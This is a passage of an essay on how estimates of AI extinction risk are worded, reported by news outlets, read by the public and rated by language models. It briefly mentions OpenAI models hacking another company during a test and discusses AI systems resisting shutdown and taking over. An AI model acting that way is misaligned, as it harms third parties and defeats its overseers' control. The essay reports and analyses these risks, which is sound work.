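Adding more words would help only up to a point. Wintle and her colleagues warn that people may struggle to remember or distinguish more than about seven terms. The Alignment Forum writer asks what to call a 99.99% chance if "virtually certain" already covers everything from 99% up, and answers that numbers become more important at such extremes. That seems right, but it makes the scale least useful for the people who disagree most about AI.

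One could instead define words specifically for risks, using lower probabilities to allow for the severity of the outcome. Teigen describes a scale for medical risks on which anything above 1% is "high", anything from 0.01% to 1% is "moderate", and anything below that is "low". Christiano's "high risk" would be correct on this scale. But students and even doctors take "high risk" to mean a probability of about 40–50% and "low risk" to mean 5–10%, which is high on the scale. If an AI researcher adopted these definitions, most of her audience would think "high risk" meant a probability of about 50%.

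### How language models read the words

Many people now get their probability words from chatbots, which also summarise what experts have written. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested whether language models assign the same probabilities to these words as people do. They asked 19 models to rate 11 words and phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", on a scale from 0 to 100, repeating each question ten times. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

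The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people do and gave almost exactly the expected numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The numbers differed most from one model to another for "possible", which is also the word people differ on most. The models' average for that word was about 51%, compared with about 37% for people, some of whom take it to mean nearly zero and others nearly 50%.

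Apart from those three fixed points, the models tended to give higher numbers than people did. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, and the models' add up to nearly 96%, so the models were on average about five points higher on each word. The difference seemed slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence for that was weak. If a chatbot describes an AI catastrophe as "unlikely" and uses the word for the same probabilities as in its ratings, its user will probably think of a lower number than the model would have given. An error of five points is small for most purposes but large when the number is 10%.

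The researchers also checked whether each model used the words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were on average 4.5 points from the original number, and Claude Opus 4.5's were 6.6 points away. A model that always answered 50 would have been about 25 points away, and four small models did worse than that. The larger models, at least, seem to use these words more consistently than a group of people would.

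All of these tests used words on their own, so they don't show whether models give "likely" a higher number when it describes something terrible. Petridis and his colleagues mention earlier work by Belem and others, who attached the words to statements and found that models gave a higher number when they treated the statement as true. People do this too, but much less. If a user asks a chatbot what a scientist meant by calling an AI takeover "likely", the number it gives might therefore depend partly on how probable it rates a takeover.

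## How the public has read estimates of AI catastrophe

In September 2026, millions of people came across an estimate of the chance that AI would kill everyone. It came from a short exchange on the social network X. Reporters repeated it in many versions that differed on what might happen, by when, how likely it was and who thought so.

### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 after three years training models there and at OpenAI. NDTV quotes most of the thread in which he explained why. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", that this was not a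 marketing stunt, and that many senior people tone down their fears for the press.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), their colleague Samuel Marks added that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years, and that more senior developers are generally more worried.

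| Who wrote it | Event | Period | How probable | Whose belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | "Could" | "The people building AI" |
| Hubinger, first sentence | AI kills everyone | None given | "Could" | "We" |
| Hubinger, second sentence | AI kills everyone | The next decade | More than 10% | His own |
| Marks | Extinction or something similarly bad | The next few years | "Could" | "AI developers" |

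Only one of these statements contains a number, and it is also the only one whose writer speaks just for himself. Hubinger later added that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Coxon's post had over 150 million views by September 10, according to Fortune (2026). MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian site that carried the BBC's report, reported 9.6 million views of Hubinger's reply. The two counts may come from different days, but on X, at least, far more people must have seen Coxon's "could" than Hubinger's 10%.

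Within about 48 hours of the posts, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence, according to another Fortune article (2026). The posts don't fully explain these reactions, since OpenAI's leaders had given their own warnings a few days earlier, and in July OpenAI's models had hacked another company during a test.

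### How the coverage changed the claim

Hubinger wrote "could" in one sentence and ">10%" in the next. CBS News combined them in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. A literal reader might take this to mean that there is a 10% chance of AI becoming able to kill everyone, which is a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it will. If there were a 10% chance that such a system exists by 2036, and a 20% chance that it then kills us, the chance of extinction would be 2%.

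Hubinger almost certainly meant his number as the probability that AI will kill everyone, since he had just said outright that it could. Most readers probably understood this, because people who say "there's a chance it could rain" mean that it may rain.

*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) leaves out "could", which makes the claim clearer, but also leaves out "more than". Someone who writes ">10%" has given a minimum and may think the chance is 12% or 50%. The article's summary also makes the 10% conditional on a lack of "proper safeguards". Hubinger's post didn't contain that condition, which would imply a lower overall estimate.

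The security site Red Hot Cyber quotes him as predicting that "the percentage will exceed 10% within the next decade", as though the risk were smaller today and rising. His words had probably been translated into another language and back.

Several writers also confused the two men's deadlines. Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036, while Coxon's ends in 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts. The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* applies the 10% to "this decade", but the article itself has "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but soon afterwards describes his number as the chance that AI "will destroy us by 2030". Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, made the opposite mistake, putting the longer period in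 a quotation attributed to Coxon.

If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years comes to only about 4% by the end of 2030. A forecaster who gave 10% by the end of 2030 would, again assuming constant risk, be giving about 22% for the full ten years. The risk needn't be constant, and someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly may think that most of it comes early or late. But readers who saw "by 2030" were given a considerably more alarming estimate than the one Hubinger had expressed.

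He wrote "we" about the belief that AI could kill everyone and "I personally" only about the number, which made it easy to mistake his opinion for his employer's. NDTV put his reply under the heading "Anthropic's Response". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport quotes the "I personally" but treats the posts as an admission by company representatives that they are building a weapon of mass destruction.

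Newport's reading has some basis. Hubinger's job is to prevent this disaster, and Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. But things going "really, really badly" is a vaguer outcome than extinction, and neither man was announcing a company forecast. The Financial Express said so, and added that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low.

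Other writers attributed the estimate to the wrong person. The Canadian newspaper L'Express reported that Coxon was convinced AI had a 10% chance of killing all humans within ten years, although his widely quoted posts contain no percentage. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* (2026) wrongly describes Hubinger as a former employee of Anthropic. These errors matter because readers who suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to impress investors will want to know whether the estimate came from someone who had left. Coxon told an interviewer for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had resigned before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Hubinger can't use that defence because he still works there.

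News coverage can also present a belief as a fact. The BBC's report circulated in at least two versions. In Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), a safety researcher warns that "he believes there is" a greater than 10% chance, while in the MyJoyOnline version he warns that "there is" one. The headline of Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* goes further, describing companies as "knowing" that AI could kill everyone within the next decade. A person with a credence of 10% may know that something is possible without knowing that it will happen. But whether AI could kill everyone within ten years is part of the dispute, and writing that companies know it could means siding with those who believe it.

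Some of the changes weakened the claim. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. Both a 10% chance and a one-in-a-billion chance are non-zero, and people normally use the term for chances they regard as tiny. A reader who saw only that phrase would have no reason to think Hubinger's estimate was high enough to justify an expensive precaution.

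The same article includes a chart of experts' estimates for "catastrophic harm" between 2025 and 2030, the highest of which is 21.5%. The data come from the University of Queensland's study, in which a catastrophe need not kill anyone. A reader who went from the text to the chart could have thought that experts put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in five.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Hubinger and others at Anthropic "do worry about this scenario", which leaves out how strongly he had put it, although the article went on to quote him. On PBS, Coxon's "people building AI" became "some working on AI development", who believed that it could threaten human life. "Some" is probably more accurate, since AI researchers disagree widely in surveys, but it is less faithful to what Coxon wrote. A reporter who thinks a source is overgeneralising can quote the source and then add the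 survey findings, instead of changing the claim without telling readers.

### Uncertainty or alarm

Axios reporters wrote that among researchers in AI laboratories, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. They thought the public was hearing a safety alarm instead, as it would if an aircraft maker gave such a figure.

People who have discussed p(doom) for years may forget how shocking a number like 10% sounds to someone new to the term. A researcher who says 10% may mean little more than "I don't know, but I can't call it negligible", and may be surprised to see her answer on a front page next to accident statistics.

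It doesn't fit Hubinger very well, though, because he was raising an alarm by any ordinary standard. He gave his number in support of a colleague who had just resigned in protest, wrote that he earnestly believed in the danger, and added that his company had no plan for dealing with it.

If the public misunderstood anything, it was probably where the number came from. Shendruk, like earlier critics of such estimates, calls the 10% "a hunch with a percent sign" and complains that readers trust it because of Hubinger's reputation. She is right that it is a hunch, though Hubinger studies the problem for a living.

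Many people didn't take the posts as a forecast of either sort. According to Axios, Hubinger's reply, which came a few weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, was widely seen as a terrible public relations mistake or as deliberate fear marketing. Newport took it as a confession. He argued that if a company's own staff think their product might kill everyone, they should stop building it, and people should be angry that they haven't. Coxon had said that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but continue because they believe nobody else will act responsibly and feel they have to get there first.

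Newport doesn't think these companies can build a superintelligence, so part of his anger was about a danger he considers largely imaginary. He was also angry about the real harm he thinks their AI agents will do. The exact number hardly matters to a reader like him, because whether Hubinger had written 5% or 50%, Hubinger would have been admitting that he thought his own industry might kill everyone.

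### What the polls asked

Several polls from 2026 come closer to showing what people concluded from a claim than views and headlines, which show only that it spread. In March, YouGov asked Americans about technology and the end of the human race. In early summer, the magazine The Argument asked voters about extinction from AI, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents the results. Politico ran a poll in the week after the two posts, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of September.

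| Poll | When | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | March | Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, 3,008 registered voters | May 29–June 3 | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% said it was likely |
| Politico, 2,064 adults | September 13–15 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
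| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Politico's three groups add up to 63%, and most outlets led with that total. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quoted Politico's summary that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day". The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that more than half believe AI could wipe out humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) changed a moderate risk to a moderate "chance" and described the majority as terrified.

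The 63% total combines people with very different beliefs. Someone who sees a "moderate risk" that AI destroys humanity may well think it won't. Ruth, who puts extinction at 8%, expects humanity to survive, but she would probably have called the risk significant and been counted with people who think our destruction is almost certain. Only the 17% clearly chose an answer that means extinction is more likely than not.

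The 63% figure is probably too low as a count of people who think AI *could* destroy humanity. Landymore reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none, and anyone who chose "very small" also thinks it could happen.

Even the 17% is hard to interpret. The Blaze described these people as believing that AI "will almost certainly destroy humanity", while Landymore wrote that they were almost certain AI "could" do so, a much weaker belief. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes the poll as being about "the odds" of extinction, but respondents did not have to give odds. If they used "almost certain" as American intelligence analysts do, about one adult in six puts the chance at 95% or more, as Eliezer Yudkowsky does. It seems more likely that many picked the strongest answer on the list to show how worried or angry they were. People also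 tend to choose stronger probability words for worse outcomes, and human extinction is among the worst.

The Argument's poll supports that suspicion. Although 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. Jain's title is too harsh in describing those who called extinction likely but ranked other issues higher as people who "don't care". A person can care about AI and still rank the cost of living and health care above it, and may also expect extinction to come long after their own death. But one would expect someone who really thought that AI would probably kill their children to put it in their top two.

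The 73% in the Quinnipiac University Poll measures concern, which is even further from a probability, since a parent can be very concerned about a 1% chance that a child has a serious illness and a fatalist can be unconcerned about a disaster he considers certain. Roughly half of that 73% were "very" concerned and half "somewhat". The question also set a low bar by asking about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival. When YouGov asked in March about concern that a technology "will cause" the end of the human race, only 41% were concerned. Public opinion may have changed between March and September, but nobody can tell how much of the 32-point gap comes from that and how much from the wording.

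People may also have had a different danger in mind from the one that worried Hubinger. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned respondents more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

To show that the September posts changed opinion, pollsters would have to ask the same question before and after them. The Quinnipiac University Poll did this with one question, on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm was 53%, hardly changed since March. The question wasn't about extinction, so the posts may still have changed opinion on that. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers concern about extinction, which rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Those three years also included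 rapid progress in AI and political argument, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a week in September.

The polls give more direct information about trust and policy. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in those leaders. The two results are compatible, since people can think a leader is sincere about a danger without trusting him to handle it.

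Politico also found that 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, at least 15% of respondents must have seen such a risk without choosing a pause. Some were undecided, and others may have thought that a pause would cost too much or wouldn't work. People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and those who voted for Donald Trump differed more over the pause than over the danger. Among Harris voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk and 58% favoured a pause, compared with 60% and 44% of Trump voters.

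### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, answered questions and objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180, who completed both surveys and whose answers could be matched.

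Unlike the pollsters, they asked for a probability. They took their question, about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They also replaced the blank space for a number with seven bands, each with a verbal label. For example, 5–20% was "unlikely" and anything above 95% was "near certain".

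Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, and afterwards it was in the 60–80% band. Kestin and Soares use the middle of each band, so they describe this as a rise from 50% to 70%. That overstates the change. Most people, 54 of the 89, chose the same band both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved up a band because just enough people moved above 60%.

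| How much people had heard about the subject before | Number of people | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One further person had heard nothing. Newcomers changed their minds most, as one would expect. The decline among the experts comes from only two people, so it may be due to chance. The audience also became surer of its answers, with the share who were very or completely confident rising from 17% to 28%.

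There are several reasons not to generalise from this survey. People who attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in the title are not typical, and half of this audience already put the risk at about even or higher before Soares began. Some may have given a higher number afterwards to be polite, although the survey was anonymous. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of his arguments from the effect of thinking about the subject for an hour.

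The 70% is conditional on companies being unimpeded, so it also leaves out the government intervention that Soares hopes for. An attendee who gave that figure, but saw an even chance that governments would intervene and remove the danger, would put the overall probability at 35%. Comparing the audience's 70% with the researchers' median of 5% is therefore misleading, as Kestin and Soares partly acknowledge.

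The result suggests that people can listen to a nearly certain speaker without becoming nearly certain themselves. Since the median was in the 60–80% band, at least half of the audience gave 80% or less after hearing him say that everyone would die. They may have discounted his confidence or been persuaded by only some of his arguments.

It can't show whether he would have moved them more or less by claiming a 10% chance. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read the same warning with different levels of confidence, such as Hubinger's "more than 10%", a bare "could" and "almost certainly". They could then ask each group how probable it thought extinction was, how much it trusted the speaker and whether it supported a pause. Neither the September polls nor the Harvard survey did this, so they can't show which wording works best for a worried speaker.

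### Percentages and odds

Any such experiment would also have to choose how people state a probability, which can change their answers enormously. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The second figure lies between the medians of the tournament's superforecasters and its AI experts, which might suggest that the public's view of the risk was fairly ordinary.

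The institute then asked the same people again in a different format. It showed them ten example probabilities stated as odds, including the 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes a US president. It asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | The first divided by the second |
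|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In the second format, the median respondent thought AI was a third as likely to wipe out humanity this century as a given baby was to become president. A 2% chance would justify some precautions, but a chance of one in 30 million would justify almost none.

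The institute introduced the odds format and the examples together, so the result doesn't show that odds alone lower people's answers. The examples may account for most of the difference. Someone who has just read about lightning and future presidents has very small numbers in mind. A request for a percentage suggests a number between 1 and 99, and many people may write "1%" or "2%" when they mean "hardly any chance". A better experiment would show one group the lightning risk as 1 in 300,000 and another the same risk as about 0.0003%, and would test both formats with common risks as well as rare ones.

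The answers of experts and superforecasters probably depend less on the question's format than the public's do, because they have more practice with probabilities and many had already thought about extinction. But even a much smaller effect would matter. If a change of format lowered the AI experts' estimate of 3% by a factor of ten, it would fall to 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters' estimate.

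Members of the general public probably had neither number in mind before the survey. Most people have no reason to decide between one chance in fifty and one in 30 million until a researcher asks them, and then the format of the questionnaire influences their answer. This is a reason to be careful with any headline about the probability "Americans" give to extinction. People may still have views on the subject, though. Someone who can't say whether the chance is 2% or far less may be quite sure that she doesn't want companies to take that risk without asking her.

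## What follows from claiming too much or too little

Evidence on whether exaggeration or understatement does more harm has to come from warnings about tornadoes, volcanoes and climate change, because no experiment has given people the same warning about AI with different degrees of confidence. But part of the answer can be calculated.

The pause in AI development from the earlier table costs 1 and removes a quarter of the risk of losing 100. If the best estimate of that risk is 10%, but the experts play it down and the government believes 1%, the government rejects the pause. It saves 1 but gives up a benefit of 2.5, so the understatement causes a net loss of 1.5. If the best estimate is 1%, but the experts exaggerate it and the government believes 10%, the government adopts the pause. The pause then costs 1 and brings a benefit of 0.25, so the exaggeration causes a net loss of 0.75.

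The decades-long ban cost 20 and removed 80% of the risk. A government that believes the risk is 95% when the best estimate is 10% will accept that cost for an expected benefit of only 8, a net loss of 12. Understatement therefore tends to do harm by blocking cheap precautions, and exaggeration by justifying very expensive ones. These sums cover only one decision, however, and people may ignore a speaker's next warning if the last one seems to have been wrong.

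### False alarms

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?*. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in places with more false alarms, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate went with 12–29% more deaths. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but didn't ask people what they had done, so the study doesn't confirm the obvious explanation that people there had stopped taking shelter.

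Surveys that did ask have produced less consistent results. In one, people's impressions of how often their county had false alarms were unrelated to the actual rate, yet the actual rate still predicted how they responded to warnings. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which draws on four surveys of 4,162 people in the Southeast, the actual rate did not predict who took protective action.

Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over well to AI. Tornado warnings come from one agency and expire within the hour, so residents can learn how often they come true. Warnings about AI come from many people who disagree with one another, and most have no expiry date. AI is also the harder case because acting on a warning is more disruptive. A family that shelters from ten tornadoes that never arrive loses an evening or two, but few governments would pause an industry again after a first pause proved unnecessary.

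A false alarm also doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated. If forecasters issue a warning whenever the chance of a tornado is 25%, three-quarters of their warnings should be false. If Ruth is right to give extinction an 8% chance, 92% of warnings like hers should be false. She can prepare her listeners for that by telling them the probability. One economic analysis of tornado warnings estimated that including probabilities would almost double the warnings' net benefit to society, because people could judge whether the risk justified taking shelter.

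Successful warnings can look like false alarms too. *On AI Doom*, an essay on the case for worrying about AI, recalls the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. Repairs cost an estimated $300–600 billion, very little went wrong at midnight, and much of the public decided that the threat had been a hoax. If governments banned superintelligence and everyone lived, Eliezer Yudkowsky would also have trouble showing that he had been right.

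### Credibility after an apparent miss

The wording of a forecast partly determines whether people still trust the forecaster after a surprise. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark told 291 people about a volcanologist who predicted how far lava would flow. Some read that it was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 kilometres, some read that there was a "20% likelihood" of this, and others read both. They all then learned that the lava had gone that far.

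The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, most after saying "unlikely" and least after giving only the number. "Unlikely (20% likelihood)" did little to protect credibility, although a number in brackets usually helps readers understand the word. In two further experiments, on floods and forest fires, a range of 10–30% preserved credibility as well as a flat 20%. The wording affected how people rated the forecaster but had no clear effect on whether they would evacuate or how much they would pay for insurance.

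This is probably because "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening. Jenkins and Harris (2020), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, found that people trust a forecaster less when the outcome goes against the direction of her phrase, even if she had thought that outcome more probable. Other experiments, in which about 860 people judged an imaginary financial adviser, tested the remaining combinations.

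| What the adviser said about a share price rising | What happened | Which wording left the adviser more credible |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely", or a 20–25% chance | It rose | The number |
| "Unlikely", or a 20–25% chance | It fell | The word |
| "Likely", or a 70–75% chance | It rose | No difference |
| "Likely", or a 70–75% chance | It fell | No difference |

If these results hold for AI, people who predict doom can't protect their credibility by choosing words over numbers, or the reverse. Someone who says AI will "almost certainly" kill everyone by 2036 would lose about as much credibility if that didn't happen as someone who says the chance is 95%.

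If nothing happens, Ruth will probably look better for having said that extinction was "unlikely" than for having said that there was an 8% chance of it. But "unlikely" may also make people think there is little evidence for the danger, as it did in the experiments on climate forecasts. Giving the number may therefore make her warning more effective now but leave her somewhat less credible later, and she may think that worthwhile.

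Participants in all these experiments judged a fictional stranger minutes after reading the forecast. Listeners who have followed a real person's warnings for ten years will have many other reasons to trust or distrust her.

### What survival would show

Carl gave a 95% chance of extinction by 2036, and Ben gave 10%. Suppose we now trust their estimates equally. If humanity has survived to January 1, 2036, an outcome Carl gave a 5% chance and Ben 90%, the odds will have moved from even to 18 to 1 in favour of Ben's estimate, and we should be about 95% confident in it. Even if we had started out trusting Carl nine times as much as Ben, we would end up favouring Ben by two to one.

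Surviving the decade is only weak evidence about Ben's forecast, however. Suppose we had trusted Ben and Ann equally, and Ann gave 1%. Our confidence in Ben would fall only from 50% to about 48%. If they kept giving 10% and 1% for each new decade, it would take about thirty decades of survival to count as heavily against Ben as one decade does against Carl.

People alive in 2036 would have good reason to think that Carl was wrong. Some people object that survivors can't learn anything from having survived, since they couldn't have observed anything else. The philosopher John Leslie answered this kind of objection with a story about a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

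They would have no such reason if Carl's 95% had been conditional on someone building superintelligence, and nobody had built it. Survival would then be as probable on Carl's view as on Ben's. For the same reason, no number of uneventful years can refute the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* while nobody builds it. Survival to a particular date also cannot refute a prediction that AI will kill us eventually.

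Extinction would support Carl over Ben by 9.5 to 1, but nobody would be alive to use that evidence. A prediction of extinction can therefore lose credibility when its date passes, but no audience will ever see it come true. Anyone who looks back over past predictions of human extinction will find that they all failed, and this would be so even if some had been well-founded estimates of 30% or 40%. *On AI Doom* adds that few of these predictions were serious, and that nuclear weapons are the only earlier danger that experts feared in a comparable way for a long time.

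People who predict extinction can still make claims that someone will be around to check. If Carl thinks AI systems will resist shutdown or cause accidents that kill thousands before they cause extinction, he can say so and give dates. Predictions of an AI takeover are also easier to confirm than predictions of extinction, since people might survive a takeover.

### Gloomy messages

A frightening message can also fail by leaving people too discouraged to act. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested a frightening message and ten other approaches to climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One group read "doom and gloom" about the consequences of climate change, and a control group read a passage of literature. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share a fact about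 food and emissions on social media. They also offered participants a dull number-checking task of up to eight pages and funded a real tree for each page completed.

The gloomy text raised willingness to share by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other approach, but people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group. It also seemed to reduce support for climate policies among people who started with low to moderate belief in climate change.

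The drop in tree planting doesn't show that gloom paralyses people, because three other approaches reduced planting too. One of them, writing a letter to a child in a future generation, raised policy support the most. The approaches that reduced planting also took the longest, so participants may have had less time or patience left for the task. Vlasceanu and colleagues think some people may have come to see planting trees as futile, but they didn't establish this.

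The loss of policy support is more worrying for people who warn about AI. Average belief in climate change was about 86% in this study, so relatively few participants were doubtful enough for the gloomy text to backfire. An audience for a warning about AI probably includes many more people who are unconvinced. But the study only supports caution about frightening descriptions, which a speaker who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% can use as easily as one who puts it at 95%. It didn't compare describing a disaster as nearly certain with describing it as possible.

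Despair might lead to violence instead of inaction. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home in April had written of "impending extinction", and that his lawyer blames a mental health crisis. One case can't show that messages of doom cause violence.

### Cautious wording and understated risk

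Some people who worry about AI think their own side has more often claimed too little than too much. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote that the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". Both figures are minimums, which are easier to defend than best guesses, and they were enough to justify the work he was explaining. But readers can't tell from them how high his best guess was, and many will remember only the 10%, or even the 1%.

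In 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe, even existential, catastrophe from AI over the next century at between 1% and 10%. One critic believed that at least four-fifths of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would have put the risk of even a narrower kind of catastrophe above 10%. If so, the charity's range left out the view of most specialists without telling readers. Another researcher doubted the critic's estimate and suggested a bet, so the charity may have been closer to expert opinion than the critic thought.

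The critic's clearest example is Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. Its original wording led journalists to conclude that the risk of a sudden or violent AI takeover was relatively low. In the other two cases the wording was cautious, but nobody has shown how readers understood it.

A low estimate needs a defence just as a high one does, though people often regard it as more modest. The same critic made this point when a philosopher put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, which implies about 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by then. Uncertainty alone is no reason to prefer 5% to 30%. There may be a good reason, since a disaster that requires many separate things to go wrong can be very improbable.

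The early days of Covid show how a cautious statement can mislead even when it is true. On February 26, 2020, as *On AI Doom* recalls, the head of the World Health Organization pointed out that there were fewer than 3,000 cases outside China, among 6.3 billion people. He didn't mention how fast the number was growing, and declined to call the outbreak a pandemic because the word might cause "unjustified fear and stigma". Two months later more than 200,000 people had died. The organisation had declared an international emergency in January, so his wording wasn't solely to blame for what governments failed to do, but someone who heard only that statement would have had little idea of what was coming.

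### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Some speakers make bold claims because they fear that expressing doubt will make them look incompetent. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence and found it limited, but admitting uncertainty did not necessarily put audiences off.

Van der Bles and three of the others followed this in 2020 with five experiments on 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. They gave people figures on subjects such as unemployment, with or without a statement that the true number might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly. Vague verbal statements caused most of the drop, while numerical ranges caused little or none.

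This is reassuring for Ruth, who says "about 8%, though I could talk myself into 2% or 25%". But the low end of her range wouldn't justify a short pause, while the high end might justify a long ban. A range around an unemployment figure seldom changes what anyone should do. Ruth is also asking for action, and most research on admitted uncertainty has involved scientists who were only giving information.

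Admitting that the evidence itself is weak seems to reduce a speaker's influence more. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* describes experiments in which people trusted health information less, and relied on it less, when told the evidence was poor or of uncertain quality. Telling them it was good made little difference compared with saying nothing. So a speaker who says her 10% estimate is a guess will probably have less influence than one who gives the same figure without comment. This gives speakers a motive to keep quiet about weak evidence, even though listeners are right to care about it.

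The intelligence assessments behind the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons warned about the limits of the evidence, but the published dossier removed those warnings or did not make them clear enough, according to Van der Bles and colleagues. After the invasion, inspectors found no active weapons of mass destruction. An official inquiry found no deliberate distortion, but it called the missing warnings a serious weakness.

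### Honesty and foreseeable misreading

Nadia, who gives extinction a 40% chance, is about to meet a minister who has asked for her estimate. She expects him to dismiss her as a crank if she says 40%, so she considers saying "at least 5%", which is true. But this would mislead him, because he would reasonably take 5% to be near her real estimate. If he were deciding on the decades-long ban, which is worthwhile above 25%, he would reject it because of her answer, even though her real estimate supports it.

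Understating the risk does more damage when other experts do it too. Suppose ten advisers each privately put the chance of catastrophe at 40% but say "at least 5%" to seem reasonable. The minister will think they agree on a figure near 5%, and an eleventh adviser who honestly says 40% will look like an extremist. Jacob Coxon has complained about this kind of problem, saying that senior people tone down their fears for the press.

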